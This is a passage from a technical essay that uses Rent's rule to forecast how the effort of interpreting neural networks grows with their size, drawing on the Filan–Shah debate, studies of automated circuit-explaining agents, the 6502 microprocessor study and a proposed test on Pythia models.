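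Errors of that size are normal. The 95% interval for the chip runs from 0.69 to 0.77, which puts the forecast between 14,000 and 42,000. The choice of partitioning program affects the forecast far more. Hagen and colleagues got exponents from 0.49 to 0.92 for the circuit Primary1. With a = 2, those exponents give forecasts from a little over 1,000 to about 330,000.

Uncertainty about a affects the forecast even more. At p = 0.73, raising a from 1.5 to 2 multiplies the forecast by 12, as much as an error of 0.18 in p would. Work on estimating a would probably do more to make the forecast usable than another decimal place of p.

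The rough estimate for small image classifiers also suggests that training would reduce the forecast only slightly. The trained networks' exponents were only 0.01 to 0.02 below those of their shuffled copies. With a = 2, the forecast for a thousandfold larger network would be 13% to 24% lower than for an equally large network with shuffled weights.

### The exponential worst case

Effort might also grow exponentially with the boundary count, if researchers had to consider every combination of active and inactive connections. Each extra connection would then double the work. A module with 16 connections would have about 65,000 combinations, one with 63 would have 9 × 10^18, and one with 252 would have 7 × 10^75. For any p above 0, the total effort would eventually exceed every power of N. The total would be linear again only if the boundary count had a fixed upper limit, which would also limit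 the effort per module.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the complexity of potential circuits grows exponentially, which makes current methods intractable at scale. But researchers don't have to examine every potential circuit. Gao and colleagues, for instance, found theirs by optimisation. Exponential growth is best treated as an upper limit for modules whose inputs interact in no regular way.

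Some evidence suggests that networks avoid such interactions when the task allows it. *Precision Machine Learning* (2022) studied networks trained to reproduce mathematical formulas. The error of a method that ignores a formula's structure shrinks as N^(−2/d), where d is the number of variables. At least at smaller sizes, the networks' errors usually shrank as N^(−2/d*), where d* is the largest number of inputs to any single step of the formula. For a formula with six variables whose steps each combine two values, cutting the error tenfold takes a thousandfold larger N at the first rate and a tenfold larger N at the second.

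A network with the formula's modules built in by hand did about as well as an ordinary dense network of the same depth. This suggests that the dense network had learned the modules on its own. Formulas are an easy case, though, because they are built from small steps.

### Filan and Shah on the cost of understanding

In 2020, Daniel Filan, first author of the clustering study of image classifiers, and Rohin Shah, who wrote a weekly newsletter on AI alignment, argued about how the effort of understanding neural networks scales. Neither used Rent's rule, but they disagreed about much the same quantity.

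Filan's *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* proposed that developers should understand a system mechanistically before deploying it, so that they could hold back dangerous systems. Shah replied in the comments that this becomes much harder as systems become more complex. He expected the difficulty to grow linearly in the best case, where networks are "nice and modular". He thought faster growth was more likely, because he did not expect interpretable modules to be easy to identify, even in networks that have them.

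Filan thought this was basically right, and gave it as the reason for his research on making networks modular and finding their modules. He and Shah agreed that modularity could make the effort roughly linear, but disagreed about how likely this was to work. Shah's best case corresponds to ap below 1 here. He doubts it because of the effort needed to find the modules, which the derivation leaves out because it takes their locations as given.

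Shah then argued that the modularity research might not be enough even if it worked perfectly and the cost grew linearly, because a mechanistically understood system could still cost 100 times as much as an unexplained one. Filan agreed that this would probably be somewhat too expensive. But if the figure came from OpenAI's efforts to understand image recognition, he thought it was too high, because researchers had learned a lot from that work about what to look for.

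Shah answered that he had "pulled a number out of nowhere" and that an estimate based on existing efforts would be much higher. Training an image classifier on ImageNet cost about $50. Researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years trying to understand one such classifier. At $250,000 a year, that is $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training.

Shah listed several corrections that would lower this figure. Counting researchers' time as part of the cost of training might halve it, and counting the search for good training settings might halve it again. Counting data collection might reduce it by another factor of ten, though he was unsure how to treat this. Together, the three would leave a factor of 1,250, still well above the invented 100.

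Neither 100 nor 50,000 should be used to calibrate a forecast. There is no data behind 100, and 50,000 is a rough figure for one kind of network, from a time when researchers were still inventing the methods. An invented number can still be useful in an argument if everyone knows it is invented. In the newsletter *The Precipice we're standing at*, Shah (2020) welcomed explicit estimates of existential risk "even if they're completely made up", because they make it easier to find the important disagreements.

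Filan also replied that the computation needed for training probably grows faster than linearly too, because a larger network needs more computation per training step and probably more steps. Using exponents from a paper on scaling laws for language models, he estimated that it grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.6. The work of understanding a network could then grow somewhat faster than linearly, though not exponentially, without becoming a larger share of the total work of training and understanding the network. Shah found the estimate reasonable.

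With a = 2, effort grows more slowly than N^1.6 if p is below 0.8. The threshold would be higher if training data grew in proportion to the number of parameters, because training compute would then grow as N². The table shows what Shah's ratio of 50,000 would become for a network 1,000 times larger, assuming that the number of parts grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

| Growth of effort | Cost ratio if training grows as N^1.6 | Cost ratio if training grows as N² |
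|---|---|---|
| N (a = 1) | 790 | 50 |
| N^1.46 (a = 2, p = 0.73) | 19,000 | 1,200 |
| N^1.56 (a = 2, p = 0.78) | 38,000 | 2,400 |
| N^1.86 (a = 2, p = 0.93) | 300,000 | 19,000 |

A falling ratio is only partly reassuring, because the absolute effort still rises by at least a factor of 1,000 in every row. People have to do much of that work, and developers can buy computing power more easily than they can find trained researchers.

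The forecast also depends on what N counts. Filan spoke of neurons, while Shah preferred parameters because a neuron with more inputs is probably harder to understand. In a fully connected network of fixed depth, 1,000 times as many parameters means only about 32 times as many neurons. With a = 2 and p = 0.73, the forecast for such a network is 24,000 times the effort if N counts parameters, but about 155 times if it counts neurons. Features are even harder to use as N, since their number depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

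Automation would reduce the resources needed for each unit of effort. ARC, a research organisation that works on AI alignment, is looking for methods that could in principle describe the algorithms inside a model while it trains. If each unit of effort took a thousandth of the resources, the same resources would cover a network 1,000 times larger if effort grew linearly with N, but only about 110 times larger if it grew as N^1.46. Filan also set a condition that rules out the easiest kind of automation. He did not want a machine learning system to do the interpreting unless researchers had already made that system transparent and verified it.

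### Whether the exponent stays constant

The forecast applies an exponent measured on small networks to large ones, which assumes that the exponent doesn't change with size. Bassett and colleagues made the same assumption across mammals. The evidence from How and Navlakha's biological networks was inconsistent on whether exponents change with size.

If the exponent does change with network size, it distorts the forecast more than an ordinary measurement error would. Suppose p is 0.73 for a network of a million parts and 0.78 for one of a billion, with the same t, b = 10 and a = 2. The effort then rises about 170,000 times, compared with 24,000 times at a constant 0.73. The distortion is greater because a real change raises the boundary count of every module in the larger network only, whereas a measurement error of 0.05 affects both networks and partly cancels out of the comparison.

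Superposition is one reason to expect p to change with model size. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports the hypothesis that superposition is more severe in larger models. On a graph of neurons and weights, more overlap between features would push p towards 1. A graph of features would avoid some of this effect, but the number of features might grow faster than the number of neurons.

Changes in architecture could also be mistaken for effects of size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit in six language models and concluded that difficulty of interpretation is "not a monotone function of model size", and that the design of the attention mechanism predicts it better. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share part of their weights, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, and removing those heads cleanly disabled the circuits.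 Models of comparable size with ordinary attention had more diffuse circuits that varied with the input. Exponents measured on several sizes of one architecture may therefore not apply to the next architecture.

A straight line on the plot does not guarantee that larger networks will follow it either. *Generative Models for Network Neuroscience* (2017) points out that many mechanisms that differ between scales produce Rentian scaling, so it need not come from a single mechanism that works the same way at every scale. If one cause shapes a network's small modules and another shapes its large ones, a still larger network may not continue the line.

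*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) shows how such an extrapolation could be tested. It covers models with a built-in module of human-understandable concepts, trained over a thousandfold range of computing power, and fits curves to their prediction error and to four measures of interpretability. All four measures improved with scale. The curves for prediction error came within 0.11 nats (a unit of information) of the true value for a model with 8 billion parameters. For the interpretability measures, the paper reports only that the predictions stayed within the possible range, which is a much weaker test. The models were also designed to be interpretable, so their improvement is poor evidence about ordinary models.

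### Whether summaries can replace modules

The derivation counts only the effort of understanding each module's interface. Filan took a similar view when Shah doubted that anyone understands how a laptop loads a website, down to the logic gates. Filan answered that understanding the intermediate subsystems and how they combine is enough, and that no one person needs to understand them all.

Shah objected that all abstractions are leaky, so the errors in each summary can hide problems as researchers build further summaries on top. He compared this to writing a program without any outside code, where bugs are still common even though the programmer presumably understands every line. Filan suggested retraining each module to match the researchers' description of it. He hoped that if they did this separately for each module, the remaining errors would be unrelated and would reduce performance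 without causing a catastrophe. Shah guessed that abstractions leak because no good leak-free ones exist, in which case retraining would not work very well.

Even a low error rate becomes a problem when there are many modules. A network of a million parts with b = 10 has about 111,000 modules above the level of single parts. If 1% of the module summaries are wrong, this network has about 1,100 wrong summaries, and one a thousand times larger has about 1.1 million. To expect no more than one wrong summary in each network, researchers would need an error rate 1,000 times lower in the larger one. If the testing needed for each module rises in inverse proportion to the error rate, the total testing effort grows as N², even when the effort of understanding the network grows linearly. Someone who only wants a broad picture of the network can tolerate the errors, but someone looking for one hidden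 fault may not be able to.

Describing how modules combine is also hard. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), working out how circuits compose and interfere is significantly harder than understanding each one alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says the field still needs a clearer theory of how low-level circuits produce abilities such as planning. Both points suggest that a is above 1, or that it rises towards the top of the hierarchy, where the forecast is most sensitive to it.

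*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions a further difficulty called the hydra effect, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one. A module's normal traffic does not show how it would respond if another part were disabled, so a summary based on that traffic could be accurate for the intact network and wrong after an intervention.

And as with the square grid, a small boundary doesn't guarantee that a short summary exists.

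### Unfamiliar concepts

Two modules with the same boundary count can differ greatly in how hard they are to understand if only one uses familiar concepts. Shah noted that people already had concepts for understanding the AI systems of 2020, and expected the work to become much harder once systems surpassed humans. Filan saw no way around this, but hoped that a concept learned from one system would help with others.

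Shah thought that image classifiers had been an easy case because people are used to looking at images. Filan considered this a minor advantage, since specialists in most fields understand the data that go into their systems. He argued that researchers could start from those inputs to understand the outputs of the first modules, then use these to understand the next ones, and so on through the network. This works only if every module's output can be expressed in terms that people can learn.

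In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah summarised John Wentworth's argument that the central problem of alignment is translating between human abstractions and those of a powerful AI system, which could be very alien. Shah liked the view but doubted that translation was the central problem.

The forecast can include unfamiliarity as a multiplier on the effort needed to understand each module. If the multiplier stays the same as networks grow, the growth rate doesn't change. If it doubles every time the network becomes ten times larger, the forecast for a thousandfold larger network rises by a factor of eight, which is equivalent to adding 0.3 to the exponent of N. Counting how many things cross a boundary would not reveal this, because the count doesn't depend on what they mean.

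### Savings from repeated modules

When the premises so far fail, interpretability usually takes more effort than forecast. The forecast also assumes that every module has to be studied from scratch, so it overestimates the effort when modules repeat. For example, understanding a memory chip with a million identical cells only requires understanding one cell and the addressing circuits.

Trained networks may contain repetition of this kind, both within a model and between models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) expects that transferring knowledge between models could greatly speed up the work. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* lists it as an open problem whether researchers can find a "standard library" of circuits common to different architectures and training runs. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that an intervention that steers one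 model may not work on another.

To see how much repetition could reduce the effort, suppose that only (N/n)^r of the N/n modules of size n are distinct, where r is between 0 and 1. Total effort then grows as N^r if ap is below r, and as N^(ap) if ap is above it. With r = 0.5, a = 1 and p = 0.73, a thousandfold larger network takes about 155 times the effort instead of 1,000 times. The Rent exponent affects the growth rate here even though a = 1, because repetition reduces the total effort spent on small modules enough for the large ones to dominate.

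With a = 2 and the same p, effort still grows as N^1.46 however much the small modules repeat. The largest modules take most of the effort, and there are too few of them for repetition to save much. A library of small circuits would therefore help most in networks that already took relatively little effort to understand.

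## Testing the forecast against recorded effort

The forecast depends on the exponent a, which sets how fast effort grows with a module's boundary count, and nobody has measured it. Measuring it would require recording effort in the same way on models of several sizes. Most published effort figures cover only one model, but they show what researchers could record.

### Hours, compute and coverage

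Working time is the most direct measure of effort. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that understanding the circuits in its attribution graphs took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If "a few hours" means three, and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each explained prompt takes about 12 hours, and the explanation still covers only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. There is no matching figure for a smaller model, so these hours don't show how effort grows with model size.

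Compute is easier to record. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training transcoders would take about 210 hours on an H100 (a high-end AI chip) for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 model, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. That is 18 times the compute for 4.5 times the parameters, or growth of about N^1.9, where N is the number of parameters.

However, the estimate for the larger model assumed 2.5 times as many features and three times as much training text. Anthropic noted in 2024 that the compute for a similar kind of dictionary grows with the number of features times the number of training steps, so these two choices account for a factor of 7.5. With the same number of features and amount of text for both models, compute would rise only about 2.4 times, which corresponds to growth of N^0.6. The growth rate depends mainly on how many features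 someone decides to look for. The two dictionaries also might not be equally good.

Another option is to fix the amount of effort and record how much of the model it explains. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for their 18-layer test model had 10 million features, a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and an average of 88 active features per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model, they used 30 million features, but the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features per token. This suggests that more capable models take more effort to explain, although the two models were also trained differently, and we can't work out a rate without their parameter counts.

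In principle, the best measure of effort is the length of an explanation that passes a test, because it doesn't depend on how fast the analyst works. The closest published figures are the sizes of pruned attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt about an acronym to four sizes. A pruned graph's completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the remaining features account for.

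| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The first doubling adds 0.12 to completeness, while the last 99 nodes add 0.04. Comparing explanation lengths across models therefore requires holding completeness constant.

A complete graph can still be wrong about the model. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features, the effects on other features correlated at 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the model better but predicted the effects of these interventions slightly less well. A stricter test can also require a much longer explanation, as when Bushnaq and colleagues needed 150 subcomponents instead of six for a single prediction.

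### Earlier comparisons across model sizes

In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind used circuit analysis to study how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The standard techniques still found the attention heads and MLPs that mattered in a model of this size. Explaining what the heads did was harder, and the explanation held only partly when the answer labels changed.

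Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 120,000 human responses to test how well people could understand 767 units from nine vision models. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and the newest seemed harder. Neither larger models nor larger datasets helped.

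This study measured the bottom level of the forecast's hierarchy, where the analyst studies single parts. If the effort per part stays about the same as models grow, total effort at that level grows in proportion to N, as the forecast assumes. The study provides no evidence about a, which describes how effort grows when parts combine into modules.

Models with a built-in module of human-understandable concepts, by contrast, scored better on measures of interpretability as they grew. *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), from Guide Labs, which builds such models, separates the effect of model size from that of training data. Larger models detect the labelled concepts more accurately and keep them more separate from the concepts they learn on their own. More training data mainly brings the concepts closer to their human labels. Curves fitted to compute alone had R² values of 0.49 to 0.75,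 while curves that treated parameters and data separately had values of 0.62 to 0.94.

The company was measuring its own product, and it measured quality instead of effort. The results are still a reason to keep training data constant in any test of model size, since a larger model trained on more text could be easier to interpret because of the extra text.

### What automated analysts have changed

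Two studies from 2026 used AI agents to explain circuits that researchers had already found. Effort is much easier to count when agents do the explaining.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested an agent on 84 small transformers built to carry out known algorithms, so the correct explanations were known. For each component of a circuit, the agent observes the component's activity, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by intervening. It can try up to three hypotheses. It then describes the task the whole circuit performs. Khan and colleagues ran the agent with several language models and also tried it on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model. The fourth column below is the cost divided by the success rate.

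| Language model | Tasks described correctly | Cost per circuit | Cost per correct description | Components explained correctly in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | $0.40 | $0.48 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | $0.92 | $1.46 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | $1.76 | $2.34 | 8 of 10 |

A dollar or two is far less than the cost of several hours of a researcher's time, but the comparison favors the agents because their circuits averaged fewer than two components and someone else had already found them. The analyst that cost the least on the small transformers performed the worst on Llama-3-8B, where it often mistook signals that only correlated with the answer for causes. Costs measured on artificial circuits may therefore be a poor guide to costs on trained ones.

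Most of the agents' failures happened when they tested their ideas. The three models in the table nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned weaker tests, though 93% of its code ran without errors.

One attention head in the Llama circuit gives a hint about the value of a. The agent first proposed that the head carries the third number to the final position, and it expected accuracy to fall when it removed the head, but accuracy didn't change. The head turned out to be a backup that matters only when two other heads are missing, so finding its role required removing all three together. A circuit of ten components has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. If backups of this kind are common, an analyst has to check combinations, and a will be well above 1.

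In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits from published research. The agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, over 4.5 rounds of experiments. Despite this extra effort, it did not consistently beat a simpler system that gave the same language model a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one step.

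Their circuits range from 8 attention heads in GPT-2 Small to 64 in LLaMA-7B, but this doesn't establish that circuits grow with model size, because the tasks differ too. Only one task appears in two models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, which are similar in size and have circuits of 18 and 14 heads for that task.

Grading the explanations was also difficult. The language model showed signs of remembering the published answer for at least one circuit. Another published answer was doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head correctly could therefore lose marks.

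### The difficulty of finding circuits

The forecast and both agent studies assume that the modules' locations are known. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation it takes to find them. Many versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve them in every case in time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size. Trying every subset of 100 neurons would take about 10^30 trials. Some versions stay hard even for networks with few layers, and some have no efficient method that guarantees a good approximation.

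More modest goals are feasible. Adolfi and colleagues show how to efficiently find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one part it cannot do without. If we add neurons one at a time, in any order, the behaviour is absent at the start and present at the end, so at some point adding a single neuron makes it appear. We can find such a neuron by testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the remaining stretch, which takes about 20 tests for a network of a million neurons. The resulting circuit may still contain many unnecessary parts.

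These results do not make interpretability impossible, because trained networks need not resemble the worst case and researchers already use approximate methods. But different approximations give different circuits. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out that the circuit can depend heavily on the performance measure and the cut-off. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), earlier work found that circuits also change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts. Recorded effort is hard to interpret if the circuit being explained changes between attempts.

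Programs such as hMetis quickly find blocks with few boundary connections, but those may not be the blocks with a function.

### The microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested what an analyst can learn about a modular device from complete data without knowing what its parts are for. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, whose close relative ran the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor and wire while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the games as three behaviours of an animal and applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

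First they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of a few hundred more stopped only some of the games. Those transistors perform simple operations, such as adding two bits, that one game needed and another did not, though a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors.

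The other methods also found patterns that explained little:

- Sorting transistors by their connections produced several "types", although the chip has only one physical type.
- Some transistors switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined had a direct role in setting it.
- Average activity in different regions had rhythms that roughly followed a power law, as in brains. These were by-products of the computation.
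- A statistical test of which regions influence which found some real links but missed the obvious influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the registers.
- Reducing the activity to six underlying signals recovered the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, without showing how the chip processes information.

The chip is modular by design. It has registers for storing numbers, a decoder for instructions and a unit for arithmetic, each built from smaller circuits of logic gates. The 1990 pin counts gave microprocessors a Rent exponent of 0.45, low enough for a forecast of linear growth even with a = 2. The neuroscience methods still failed, because they were applied to single transistors or whole regions and did not describe the chip in terms of units such as registers or adders.

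The choice of behaviours was part of the problem. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so removing a transistor reveals little about any one of them. Jonas and Kording thought the removals would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation.

Jonas and Kording agree that engineers understand such chips. Engineers have a name for every module and know how its outputs depend on its inputs. The chip's layout was small enough that one engineer, Bill Mensch, drew most of it by hand, according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*. *The MOnSter 6502* describes a working replica made from separate components, with the main design work done in about six months of 2015. The replica can replace the original chip in computers that run slowly enough. The engineers' ability to design the original chip is better evidence of understanding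 than the replica is, since someone could copy the wiring without knowing what it does.

The wiring, and therefore the Rent exponent, was the same for the engineers and the neuroscience methods, but the engineers knew the design hierarchy. Nobody has such a hierarchy for a trained network. The forecast can therefore predict how effort grows only for an analyst whose methods and concepts stay equally suitable as the network gets larger.

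The 6502 would also be a good test case for the Rent measurement itself. Its wiring and modules are known, and its 3,510 transistors can be halved about 11 times. An analyst could check whether the blocks that hMetis finds match the registers and the arithmetic unit.

### A test on one model family

A fair test needs models that differ in size but in little else. The Pythia language models are a good candidate because they range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and share their training data. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a public library that makes attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. The test would use the merged and averaged graphs recommended earlier, made with the same text for every model. Each model's dictionaries should be just large enough to reach the same level of completeness, and the compute this takes is a useful second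 record of effort.

For each model, the analyst would measure the Rent exponent by counting distinct features at each boundary, using the same partitioning programs and at least 50 rewired controls.

The next step is to list perhaps 50 behaviours that even the smallest model performs reliably. Each should involve one operation where possible, to avoid the problem with the video games. The behaviours should be new, because an agent may have memorised published circuits. Every behaviour needs several paraphrased prompts, and the performance measure and cut-off must stay fixed throughout.

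An automated analyst would then explain the blocks that each behaviour uses, from small blocks to large ones, relying on its own summaries of the smaller blocks. It would have to use the same language model, prompts and tools throughout, because switching to a newer, more capable agent halfway through could hide any growth in effort. An explanation would pass if it correctly predicted the effects of interventions that the analyst had not yet tried, including some that disable several parts at once.

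The log should include tokens, experiments and running time. Tokens spent reading the list of connections should be counted separately, since they grow in proportion to the boundary count however easy the block is to understand. The analyst also has to keep working until its explanation passes. Khan and colleagues' agent studies one component at a time and stops after three hypotheses, so its total effort can hardly grow faster than the number of components. Such a limit would make effort look linear for any network. If a budget limit is unavoidable, unexplained blocks must stay in the results, recorded as needing at least as much effort as the limit allowed.

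Within each model, the slope of log effort against log boundary count gives the exponent a. Multiplying the average effort per block at each level by the number of blocks there, then summing over levels, estimates the total effort for the whole network. This estimate will be too low if the listed behaviours use unusually simple blocks.

### Comparison with parameter count

The Rent forecast is worth making only if it beats a forecast based on parameter count alone. If the exponent and coefficient are the same at every size, the Rent forecast approaches a power of the number of parts, N, as N grows. If N also grows as a power of the parameter count, fitting a power of the parameter count to the recorded effort would then work just as well.

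One advantage of the Rent forecast is that it needs effort records from only one model. Suppose the smallest model has p = 0.80, and doubling a block's boundary count multiplies the effort by 2.8, so a is about 1.5. Then ap = 1.2, and a model with 100 times as many parts should take about 250 times the effort. Someone forecasting from size alone, with records from one model, has no basis for choosing a growth rate and would probably assume that effort grows in proportion to size, which gives 100 times the effort. An error of 0.05 in p changes the Rent forecast by a factor of 1.4, giving a range of about 180 to 350, so the test could still distinguish the two forecasts. With only ten times as many parts, the forecasts would be 16 and 10 times the effort, and ordinary variation between runs could hide the difference.

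A second comparison uses models of the same size with different exponents. An analyst could train some models with sparse weights, or with a penalty on connections between clusters, and check that their exponents differ from those of the ordinary versions. Parameter count predicts the same effort for models of equal size, while the Rent forecast predicts less for those with lower boundary counts. Sparse models may also have individual features that are easier to understand, so the comparison should count only the extra effort of combining parts.

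The analyst should record all forecasts before starting on the larger models. These should include a power law in parameter count, fitted to the three smallest models, as a stronger baseline than assuming linear growth.

### Results that would count against the forecast

The most damaging result would be that blocks of the same size take equally long to explain whether they have 50 boundary connections or 500. The forecast's main assumption, that effort depends on boundary count, would then be wrong, and a good prediction of the total effort would be a coincidence.

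The forecast would also fail if the value of *a* changed with model size. For example, *a* might be 1.2 in the smallest model and 1.8 in the largest because larger models have more backup parts. The relation between boundary count and effort would still hold within each model, but no one could use a small model to predict the effort for a large one.

Effort might instead rise by the same factor for every block in the larger models, perhaps because their concepts are less familiar to the analyst. The forecast would then be too low even if a and p stayed constant.

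There would be no reason to measure the Rent exponent for forecasting if both a fitted power of parameter count predicted effort on the two largest models as accurately as the Rent forecast did, and models of equal size but different exponents took equal effort. There would also be no reason to measure it if the rewired controls' exponents gave equally accurate forecasts, because the useful information would then come from the number of parts and links, not from how training arranged them.
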